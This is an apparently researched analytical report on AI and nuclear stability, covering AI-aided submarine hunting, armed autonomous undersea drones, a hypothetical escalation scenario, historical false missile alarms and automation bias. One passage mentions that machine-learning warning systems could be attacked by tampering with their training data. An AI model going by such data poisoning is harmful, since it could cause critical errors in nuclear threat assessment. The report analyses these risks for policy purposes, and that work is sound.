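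Transparent Ocean covers waters close to China, where American attack submarines would operate in a war over Taiwan. A Chinese think tank cited by Asia Times counted at least eleven American attack submarines in the South China Sea in 2024, but only one American missile submarine. If Transparent Ocean works, its first effect on nuclear forces would therefore probably be to protect China's own missile submarines from American attack submarines.

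Chinese claims about AI became much bolder in 2025. A study from the country's defence industry suggested that AI could make it almost impossible for submarines to escape, according to Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* in the South China Morning Post. The system reportedly combines data from many sensors into a live picture of the sea and decides where to search next and how to respond when a submarine zigzags or releases decoys. The 5 per cent figure comes from the researchers' simulations, in which the AI located and tracked the submarine in about 95 per cent of cases, according to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*.

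A simulated success rate depends on the detection ranges, noise and evasive tactics its designers assumed. The press also reported a rate of finding submarines as a rate of destroying them, although finding a submarine does not guarantee a successful attack. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, whose assessment Asia Times summarises, say such results would require layers of connected active and passive sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the sounds of enemy vessels. They found no evidence that China had developed and tested the network to that level. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the claim is psychological warfare, though it could still describe a real research programme.

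Several Western analysts also expect the sea to become easier to search, without relying on the Chinese figures. David Stupples, quoted by Asia Times, thinks AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. He mainly argues that software can combine many weak sources of information and run continuously. Another Asia Times article describes how engineers could turn a fibre-optic cable across an ocean into a giant hydrophone by measuring the tiny disturbances that pressure waves cause in the fibres. It also describes cheap, uncrewed surface ships that can tow sonar for months. *Transparent Oceans?*, by the Australian researchers Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, examines future detection technology as a scientific question and warns in its subtitle that countering it "may be insuperable".

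The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that the US military should assume drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. According to the article, small, slow drones are hard for a submarine to hear, which weakens the assumption that it will notice a follower and evade it. The article also notes that such drones still need better propulsion, more energy storage and more sensitive sonar.

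These forecasts are most convincing when they combine several improvements. The search formula assumes that drones are the only sensors. A cable that narrowed a submarine's position to 50,000 km² would cut the number of drones needed for a 63 per cent chance of finding it in a day to about 40. Better batteries, quieter motors and cheaper hulls would also help. Sanchez found that no single technology threatens the submarines, but that doesn't by itself rule out a threat from several combined. However, each sensor in a combination adds false contacts and needs a communication link that an enemy can jam or cut. The size of the ocean is also a problem. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that NASA had once layered enough sensors to see everything in a small stretch of coastal water, but that nobody could do this across an entire ocean.

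### Ports and straits

Drones are most likely to find and follow a submarine where its route is predictable. A submarine leaving port is visible to satellites until it dives, so a drone waiting outside the port doesn't have to search for it. US attack submarines used this method against the Soviet fleet. David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that the Navy could count Soviet missile submarines in port and at sea and had an attack submarine following those on patrol. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States would have to follow each Chinese missile submarine from the start of its patrol, because the boats weren't loud enough to find reliably once a crisis had begun.

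Straits offer a similar advantage, because a searcher only has to cover a line across the strait rather than an area of open sea. With the illustrative detection radius of 5 km, 25 drones side by side would span the 250 km of the Miyako Strait. With a radius of 1 km, the low end of the Chinese estimates for a towed array and a slow submarine, it would take 125. Seabed arrays could do part of the searching without using up batteries. Clark and Walton, analysts at the Hudson Institute in Washington, want the US Navy to use uncrewed sensors for more of its detecting, tracking and trailing of submarines, to free its attack submarines for other tasks. But a line of sensors only detects submarines that cross it, and a Chinese submarine that can reach its targets from the South China Sea may never need to pass through the Miyako Strait.

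The defender also knows where its submarines are at risk of being followed. The US Navy escorts its missile submarines with armed vessels between their ports and the places where they dive. A navy can search the approaches to a port with active sonar, send drones along the hull to look for tracking devices, and check for followers as the submarine leaves. This takes little effort because a follower has to stay close behind. In the 1970s the CIA judged that the Soviet navy considered trailing Western missile submarines a "risky and unworkable scheme", partly for this reason. Drones make the risk somewhat more acceptable, since their owner can lose one and send another.

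A drone that survives these defences still has to keep up with a boat that may be faster and can stay at sea for months, so its most realistic job is to report the departure and follow until an attack submarine or an aircraft can take over. Against a large fleet, drones would have to do this for many submarines at once. Britain's missile submarines all sail from one base in Scotland. Often only one is on patrol, so a single successful handover could expose every warhead Britain has at sea.

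## What happens when undersea drones carry weapons?

A drone following a missile submarine can lose it or report its position. If the drone carries a torpedo, it can also sink the submarine, and the people who sent it may have no way to call the drone off. Large drones can fire torpedoes or lay mines, while smaller ones can carry an explosive charge and blow up against their target. Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, distinguishes drones from torpedoes because a navy can reuse drones, but notes that one-way attack drones increasingly blur this distinction.

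Weapons that select a submarine by themselves are older than modern AI. In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a mine with a torpedo inside. Once moored, it listened for sounds that matched a hostile submarine and then released the torpedo without anyone's approval. The Navy planned to lay CAPTOR in wartime, and the mine stayed where it was put, but an armed drone can travel into the waters where missile submarines patrol, even in peacetime.

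### Why the sea forces autonomy

The operator of an aerial drone can usually watch through its camera and break off an attack. This is rarely possible underwater, because seawater absorbs radio signals. According to Furgolle, only radio waves at very low frequencies get through, and those between 3 and 30 kHz penetrate just a few tens of metres. Transmitting them requires an antenna at least several kilometres long. A drone near the surface might receive a short coded order this way, but it couldn't reply.

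Sound carries much farther but is slow. At about 1,500 metres a second, it takes 67 seconds to travel 100 km, so a question and its answer take more than two minutes. It also carries little data. Daniel Kilfoyle and Arthur Baggeroer, who reviewed underwater modems in 2000, found that the range in kilometres multiplied by the data rate in kilobits per second rarely exceeded 40. That allows about 400 bits a second over 100 km in good conditions. A brief position report would take a second or two, but a one-megabyte sound recording would take five and a half hours. Any listener could also tell which direction the transmission came from.

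The drone's computer can work around the low data rate by analysing the recording on board and sending only a contact report with an estimated position, a time and a margin of error. Stefanick notes that this cuts the amount of data by many orders of magnitude but loses some information. An officer ashore who receives the message "attack submarine, 80 per cent" can't listen to the recording and judge independently.

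To communicate, a drone can also raise a mast, release a buoy or tow an antenna near the surface. Furgolle considers none of these particularly suitable for small drones, and a drone that comes up may lose track of the submarine or be seen. The owner therefore has to decide before departure what the drone may do between contacts. If it checks in every 12 hours, an order to stop could take up to 12 hours to reach it.

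The software is not ready for that much responsibility. Furgolle describes fully autonomous military operation underwater as still "embryonic" and says most of today's drones depend on remote control or supervision. Object recognition is also less advanced underwater than on land or in the air.

### The large drones

Most of the figures below come from Horowitz, who collected them from public sources for his February 2026 testimony. They are mainly manufacturers' claims and analysts' estimates.

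| Drone | Length | Top speed | Range | Possible weapons | Last firmly dated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, two largest designs | about 40 m | 37 km/h | 18,500 km | Torpedoes, mines, smaller drones | Trials in the South China Sea, autumn 2025 |
| China, AJX-002 | 17–20 m | about 55 km/h | at least 1,850 km | Torpedoes, mines | Beijing parade, September 2025 |
| China, UUV-300 | 11.5 m | 9 km/h | 830 km | Torpedoes | Trade exhibition, 2024 |
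| United States, Orca | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km | Mines, later perhaps strike weapons | First delivery, December 2023 |
| Australia, Ghost Shark | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km | Strike weapons | Production order, September 2025 |

The figures for the AJX-002 are especially weak, because Horowitz infers its range from its size and gives two different lengths. The 40-metre drones almost certainly can't cover their full range at top speed, since the energy needed per kilometre rises roughly with the square of speed. If the range of 18,500 km assumes a speed of about 9 km/h, a drone travelling at 37 km/h would use about 16 times as much energy per kilometre and run out of energy after about 1,150 km. At the slower speed, the full distance would take nearly three months.

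Horowitz describes sea trials of the two largest Chinese designs but no test in which they fired a weapon. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) writes that the Chinese navy has brought undersea drones into its operational force or is about to. He adds that the navy's experts generally assume China is behind the United States in autonomous vessels. China is ahead on size, at least, because the United States has no programme comparable to the 40-metre drones.

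In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that Orca was at least three years late and 64 per cent over its original cost estimate. The Navy planned to use it first to lay mines, including Hammerhead, a successor to CAPTOR. Australia committed A$1.7 billion in September 2025 to buy dozens of Ghost Sharks from the defence company Anduril. Furgolle also reports American experiments with launching drones through submarines' torpedo tubes. An attack submarine could then stay outside a rival's defended waters and send a drone in.

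Nobody can tell from a distance whether a large drone is carrying mines or survey instruments. Horowitz thinks this gives China an advantage, because uncertainty about a drone's location, payload and mission can make an opponent more cautious. Near a missile submarine, the same uncertainty could make the defender less cautious, because it has to allow for the worst case.

### Poseidon

Poseidon, the Russian drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead, runs on a nuclear reactor. Its existence became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a page from a military briefing, apparently by accident. The page described a weapon that would destroy economic sites on an enemy's coast and leave wide areas too radioactive to use. Putin formally presented Poseidon in March 2018 as one of several weapons that could get past American missile defences, whose interceptors are built to stop ballistic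 missiles and cannot stop a weapon that arrives underwater.

Horowitz gives Poseidon's reported length as 24 metres and its range as about 18,500 km, while Furgolle gives a length of 22 metres. According to Furgolle, its reactor apparently uses liquid-metal coolant and was probably designed to run in short bursts rather than for long service. That would make it more like an enormous torpedo than a patrolling drone.

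In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the drone had run on its reactor for a time. He didn't say how far it went, and the account rests on his word. Stefanick identifies the large submarine Belgorod as designed to launch Poseidon. Russia launched a second such submarine, the Khabarovsk, a few days after Putin's announcement, but a new submarine needs trials before it can go on patrol.

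Russia has not explained how Poseidon finds its way. It would have to cross an ocean without satellite navigation, probably by tracking its own movements and comparing the seabed with a stored map. A weapon aimed at a harbour wouldn't need great precision or modern AI, because the target doesn't move and humans would choose it in advance.

It is also unknown whether Russia could recall a Poseidon. At an assumed 100 km/h, a journey of 7,000 km would take almost three days, compared with about half an hour for a ballistic missile. Governments could agree a ceasefire while the drone was still on its way. A radio receiver would let Moscow cancel the attack, but the drone would have to come near the surface to use it, and Russian planners might worry that an enemy could jam or imitate the signal. If Poseidon is purely for retaliation after a nuclear attack, they may have seen little need for a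 recall system. The lack of one would be more dangerous if Russia sent a Poseidon to wait near an enemy coast during a crisis.

### How a conventional hunt becomes a nuclear threat

*Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) described the main danger long before there were armed drones. It examined a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union in northern Europe. NATO would want to sink Soviet attack submarines before they reached the convoys crossing the Atlantic, but many of those submarines operated in the same waters as Soviet missile submarines. A NATO commander with a faint contact might be unable to tell which kind it was, and might sink a missile submarine by mistake. Moscow would see its second-strike force shrinking without knowing whether the loss was an error or the start of a disarming attack.

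In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) describes such pressure as a natural part of conventional war rather than a freak accident. His definition, quoted in a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, covers operations that threaten the main parts of a state's nuclear forces as well as those that damage them. Under that definition, drones that follow several missile submarines at once could create the pressure without firing.

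In its 1986 Maritime Strategy, the US Navy openly planned to attack Soviet missile submarines during the conventional phase of a war. Posen told Filipoff, in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that this would have turned the conventional phase into the opening of a nuclear counterforce attack. He feared that the Soviets might use nuclear weapons to warn the United States off. He also worried that the Navy might have pressed to rush attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis so that they could follow missile submarines from port.

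Drones would make it cheaper to rush forces out to hunt an enemy's submarines during a crisis. Acton, Li and Zhao argue in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) that a country may be unable to tell whether an enemy is hunting its attack submarines or its missile submarines. They expect the problem to be especially severe with undersea drones, because a navy can use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk. Drones that had waited outside a port for years might cause less alarm than a group that arrived during a crisis, but the defender would also have had years to remove them.

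In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to hunt Chinese attack submarines close to China's coast. Erickson describes a new class of these, the Type 093B, which can launch cruise missiles at ships and land bases. China's current missile submarine, the Type 094, is related to the earlier Type 093 attack submarine, which could make the two harder to tell apart by sound. If, for example, a group of armed drones met three missile submarines and had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking each for an attack submarine, the chance of at least one mistake would be 27 per cent. China has only about six missile submarines, so losing one would remove about a sixth of the fleet.

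The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that if China feared for its missile submarines, it could fire their missiles early and use the ships and aircraft that protect them more aggressively. At the time, the missiles had a range of 7,200 km, so in a crisis the submarines would have had to break out into the Pacific to bring the continental United States within range. The longer-range JL-3 gives them less need to make that dangerous passage, but they would then stay in the waters where American forces would be hunting China's other submarines.

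Stefanick finds that the United States no longer emphasises attacks on missile submarines in its public strategy. But he also quotes the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes, who wrote in 2020 that the US Navy had let it be known that it was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines in their bastions. So Russian planners can't safely assume that a drone in the Barents Sea is looking only for attack submarines.

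Russia and China might respond differently. Acton and colleagues think Russia could disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats, and in extreme circumstances carry out a limited nuclear strike. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but if it dispersed its missiles to protect them, the United States could think it was preparing to fire them. Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that China might come to see limited nuclear escalation as its least bad option.

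Some analysts think these fears are exaggerated. An article on the website of Arcanum Global argues that American planners take extraordinary care to avoid attacking nuclear arsenals and that it is possible to tell nuclear-armed submarines from conventional ones. An experienced sonar crew with a good recording may be able to tell them apart, but no public test shows that a drone's software can do it reliably in wartime. Even if it can, the defender still has to guess which submarines the drone is hunting. A better reason to think the fears are exaggerated is that Russia and China also have many land-based missiles, some of them mobile, so losing one or two submarines wouldn't disarm either country. The danger grows if those missiles are under attack at the same time.

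### A hypothetical encounter

Suppose that, during a crisis over Taiwan, an armed American drone is waiting outside a Chinese submarine base. It checks in by satellite every 12 hours and has just done so.

1. **At the start**, the drone detects a submarine leaving port. Its software classifies the vessel as an attack submarine, but it is a missile submarine. The drone follows without reporting, because surfacing could mean losing contact.
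2. **After three hours**, the submarine crosses a field of Chinese seabed sensors. A cable carries the data ashore, and officers there learn that something is following their boat. They can't tell whether it has a crew or weapons.
3. **After four hours**, a Chinese escort ship attacks the follower with a torpedo. If the drone's instructions allow self-defence, it may fire back in the direction of the threat, and the missile submarine may be the nearest vessel in that direction. In this case the drone sinks without firing.
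4. **Over the next hour**, Beijing tries to find out whether its submarine is safe. It can send a message by very low frequency radio, but the captain has heard an explosion and doesn't want to reveal his position by answering.
5. **After twelve hours**, the drone misses its scheduled contact. Washington doesn't know whether it has flooded, lost power or come under attack.

For most of that time Beijing knows there has been a fight but not who sent the intruder or whether its own submarine has survived, while Washington doesn't know that anything has happened. If China disperses its mobile missiles as a precaution, American satellites may detect the launchers moving before Washington has reason to connect the movement with a missing drone. If the escort were also a drone, and both drones had instructions to return fire, the exchange would be autonomous escalation.

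Crewed submarines have had dangerous encounters too. In 1992 a Russian attack submarine hit the USS Baton Rouge close to the Russian coast near Murmansk. Both submarines returned to port, and their crews could explain what had happened. But if a drone sinks, its owner has only its last report, and the other side may recover the wreck first. The Center for Maritime Strategy lists malfunctions, collisions and misread behaviour among the risks of sending drones close to missile submarines.

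On the other hand, governments find it easier to ignore the loss of a machine than the deaths of a crew. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A similar loss underwater in peacetime would probably end in a protest or in silence. The hypothetical encounter is more dangerous because it happens in a crisis, involves a nuclear-armed submarine and leaves both governments uncertain.

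### Incidents so far

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 90 km from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A glider is a slow drone that moves by changing its buoyancy. The crew of the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, had been about to recover the glider and demanded it back by radio. The Pentagon said the glider was collecting unclassified data on temperature and salinity. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days later.

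The American crew saw the seizure, and the two governments quickly established whose drone it was. Ownership and responsibility are harder to establish when nobody sees the event. In 2020 Indonesian fishermen found a glider that closely resembled China's Sea Wing, but Indonesia did not publicly confirm its owner. In 2021 Norwegian researchers found that several kilometres of cable were missing from an undersea monitoring network, and investigators never publicly identified who had taken it.

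The first claimed drone attack on a submarine came on 15 December 2025. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said its Sub Sea Baby underwater drone had struck a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk and put it out of action. It released a video of a large explosion beside the berth. Russia's Black Sea Fleet denied that the attack had damaged any vessel. Satellite images showed damage to the pier near the submarine's stern, but they can't show the hull's condition below the waterline.

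The explosion is well documented, but the extent of the damage to the submarine is not. Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the drone attacked a diesel-electric submarine in a known berth and didn't have to find it at sea. The attack still showed that an underwater drone can carry a large explosive charge into a defended naval port. Kilo-class submarines carry Kalibr cruise missiles, which Western analysts believe can also carry nuclear warheads. Yet Russia did not publicly treat the incident as an attack on its nuclear forces.

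### An unsettled legal status

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a vessel that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries its markings, has an officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. A drone can meet the first two conditions. Whether an officer and operators ashore can meet the other two is disputed, especially if they can't contact the drone for hours.

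Whether an armed drone counts as a warship affects what other states may do to it. Foreign governments cannot legally seize a warship on the high seas, because it has sovereign immunity. When China seized an American underwater glider in 2016, the United States claimed this immunity for it, while China treated it as a stray object. Under American naval doctrine, drones on government service have immunity whether or not they count as warships, but other states don't have to accept that reading.

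Under the traditional rule, only warships may carry out attacks at sea in wartime. Some lawyers would avoid the question of whether an armed drone is a warship by treating it as a weapon that belongs to the ship that launched it, much like a torpedo. That argument is less convincing for a drone that leaves from a port and travels alone for weeks.

Submarines and other underwater vehicles exercising the right of innocent passage within 12 nautical miles of a foreign coast must travel on the surface and show their flag. A drone waiting submerged in those waters would break this rule. Farther out, the United States considers military surveillance lawful, but China objects to much of it within 200 nautical miles of its coast.

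The law is also unclear on when a state may use force in response to an attack on a drone. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence, but it didn't consider vessels without crews. A government could argue that the loss of an expensive drone meets the same standard, and its opponent could argue that it doesn't because nobody was hurt.

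The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. If these rules applied to armed drones, a drone that remained ready to attack for days without contact with its operators would be hard to defend legally. But the convention was written for much simpler weapons, and states have not agreed whether a drone is legally a mine, a torpedo or a ship.

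## Does AI make missile warning safer or more dangerous?

A missile warning system can miss a real attack, or it can report an attack that isn't happening. More sensitive sensors miss fewer attacks but usually raise more false alarms. Supporters of AI hope better software can reduce both kinds of error and leave leaders more time to think. Critics fear the software will add errors that nobody recognises in time.

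### From satellite to president

The fullest official account of the American warning chain comes from two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The satellites and radars are newer today, but the sequence still holds in outline:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile. A computer compares it with recordings of earlier launches, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar.
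2. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. They detect a solid object rather than heat, so whatever misled the satellite probably won't mislead the radar too.
3. Computers send the results to the command posts. In 1980 these were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve site.
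4. Duty officers discuss suspicious detections in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in senior officers, and crews start to protect aircraft and command posts.
5. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president. By October 1980 this had never happened.

Computers do most of the work in steps 1 to 3, and people do most of it in steps 4 and 5. The wait between the satellite report and the radar report uses up much of the available time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, and the older radars gave about 15. A president who wanted both reports might have to wait ten minutes or more for the second.

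Machine learning could change every part of this work, including what the president hears.

| Task | What conventional software does | What machine learning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds hot spots and moving objects | Finds fainter signals among clutter |
| Discrimination | Compares signals with stored missile signatures | Learns which combinations of speed, shape and altitude indicate a missile |
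| Data fusion | Combines sensor tracks by fixed rules | Links tracks with video, images and intelligence reports |
| Prediction | Calculates where a missile will land | Estimates how it may manoeuvre or what the enemy may do next |
| Briefing | Displays numbers, tracks and times | Writes summaries and attaches confidence scores |

American missile warning computers still mostly follow fixed rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe software that uses such rules to identify a launch and its course, then passes the result to human operators to validate. They also describe Pathfinder, a newer NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

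The Pentagon's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Defense Innovation Unit call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, asks for software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports, predicts how threats will behave and issues alerts with confidence scores. The software should display new data within five seconds, preferably two, and its alerts have to suit "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The call describes what the Pentagon wants to buy, so it doesn't show that such software works. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman and BAE have each teamed up with AI companies on missile defence, where similar software would help to allocate scarce interceptors.

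### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

Suspicious detections were routine in the years for which figures are public. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about possible threats to North America. They counted another 69 in the first half of 1980, or one every two to three days. Thousands of other conferences dealt with harmless events and adjustments to the sensors. Only four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference.

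One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same alarm. William Odom, a White House military aide, learned by telephone of a supposed launch off Oregon and wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained.

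The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much larger. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that screens at NORAD showed a full-scale Soviet attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. SAC and the Pentagon saw the same attack, so it didn't look like a local fault. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation.

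NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The best-known story about these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then reported 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to 1979. The figure of 2,200 fits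 1980 better, because the fault that year produced only twos and zeros, but that fault couldn't have produced 250.

On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD's staff told SAC that they saw nothing, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display then cleared and showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones. Within minutes the officers concluded that the data was false, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the command posts' displays did not match. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

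Hart and Goldwater traced the error to the way NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent them messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some zeros to twos, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. When engineers ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June, the error returned and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, ranked this second alarm below a threat assessment conference, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, later listed it as one.

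Officials disagreed about how dangerous the errors had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right if GAO meant alerts and take-offs rather than launches. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan of Stanford University argued that the same errors could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

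### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its control centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. He told the BBC that he was certain only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Soviet investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds at an angle that the system's designers hadn't allowed for.

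The evidence supports a smaller claim than the popular one that Petrov's judgement alone prevented a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything. If he had reported an attack, retaliation would still have required the General Staff to accept his report without support from the radars and the political leadership to order a strike. When an event at the United Nations honoured Petrov in 2006, Russia's mission there said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Moscow had an interest in saying so, but the statement is consistent with the Soviet system's having radars to check its satellites.

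Petrov kept a false report from reaching nervous Soviet leaders as a confirmed attack. The Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a secret American review from 1990, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that Washington may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" in 1983. His decision made war less likely, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody knows how those leaders would have reacted.

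His reasoning about the number of missiles wouldn't work against every attack. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a single rocket rising off Norway. It looked like a missile from an American submarine, and one warhead exploding high over Russia could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. The rocket was actually carrying instruments to study the northern lights. The radar had worked properly, but officials hadn't passed on to its crew a letter Norway had sent Moscow weeks earlier about the launch. Within minutes, operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some analysts doubt that the alarm was as serious as his remark suggested.

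### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 10 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of all alarms would be real, even though the sensor seems very reliable.

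If a second sensor has the same performance and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but repeat only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors is then real 99 per cent of the time. If the second sensor instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain, and an alarm from both is real only 16 per cent of the time.

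| Evidence in the example | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating half of the false alarms | 16% |
| Two independent sensors | 99% |

An independent second sensor therefore helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. AI could improve the first sensor while making the two less independent. If the same program processes data from both, a fault in it can affect both results. If this happened on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the chance that an alarm from both sensors is real would drop from 99 to about 49 per cent.

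The November 1979 alarm was a correlated error of this kind. Three command posts displayed the same simulated attack, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. In June 1980, the displays disagreed, which helped officers see that the data was false. At that time, satellites and coastal radars sent their data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four command posts, and NORAD sent its own analysis separately. A single fused picture would be easier to read but could prevent officers from comparing these sources.

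The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to between 3 and 4 per cent a year, which is high for peacetime. If the daily chance were 1 in 10 million, even two independent sensors that both reported an attack would be right only 9 per cent of the time. But if leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, a single alarm would raise it to 91 per cent, so they could believe a false alarm that they would doubt in peacetime.

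NORAD had false alarms more often than the example assumes. It held four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about seven per 1,000 days. At that rate, and with the same chance of attack, only a little over 1 per cent of alarms from one sensor would be real.

### What the software cannot have learned

A machine-learning system recognises what resembles its training examples. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no recordings of one. They have data from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, and they have to simulate the rest. This would have been a serious weakness during the 1979 false alarm, when the warning data came from a simulated Soviet attack. Software trained on such simulations could have classified the alarm as real with great confidence.

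Ordinary days provide data on false alarms, but collecting enough takes years. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 days, its owner has to run it for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm. For one in 10,000 days, the trial would last 82 years. Engineers can save time by replaying old recordings, but these contain only conditions that sensors have already recorded, and new conditions can cause false alarms. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack.

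New weapons create a similar problem, because a program that has learned ballistic paths may misjudge where a hypersonic glider is going or fail to classify it as a missile. Mishra and Reiner write that specialised AI often needs retraining when its environment changes. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to continuously update its models of weapon performance in real time. That would help with new missiles, but a model that changed during a crisis would no longer be the one engineers had tested.

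An enemy can also exploit the patterns a warning system has learned. It could fire decoys that resemble warheads, or disguise a real launch as a space launch. It could also vary its missile exercises over several years to test how the system reacts. SIPRI warns that attacks on the integrity of machine-learning systems could cause critical errors in threat assessment. One such attack is tampering with training data, which would require access to the data, for instance through a cyber intrusion.

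A confidence score can hide all of these problems. A score of 95 per cent is meaningful only if about 95 of every 100 such alerts turn out to be real. Nobody can check this for nuclear attacks, as weather forecasters can every day for their forecasts, so the score mainly reflects how closely the data matches the developers' examples.

### Would officers overrule the machine?

Experiments on automation bias give some reason for concern. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students missed it much more often than students without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice, even though their accurate instruments contradicted it.

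People can trust a machine even after seeing it fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency in a building where a robot was guiding visitors. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Experience can change how much people rely on a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

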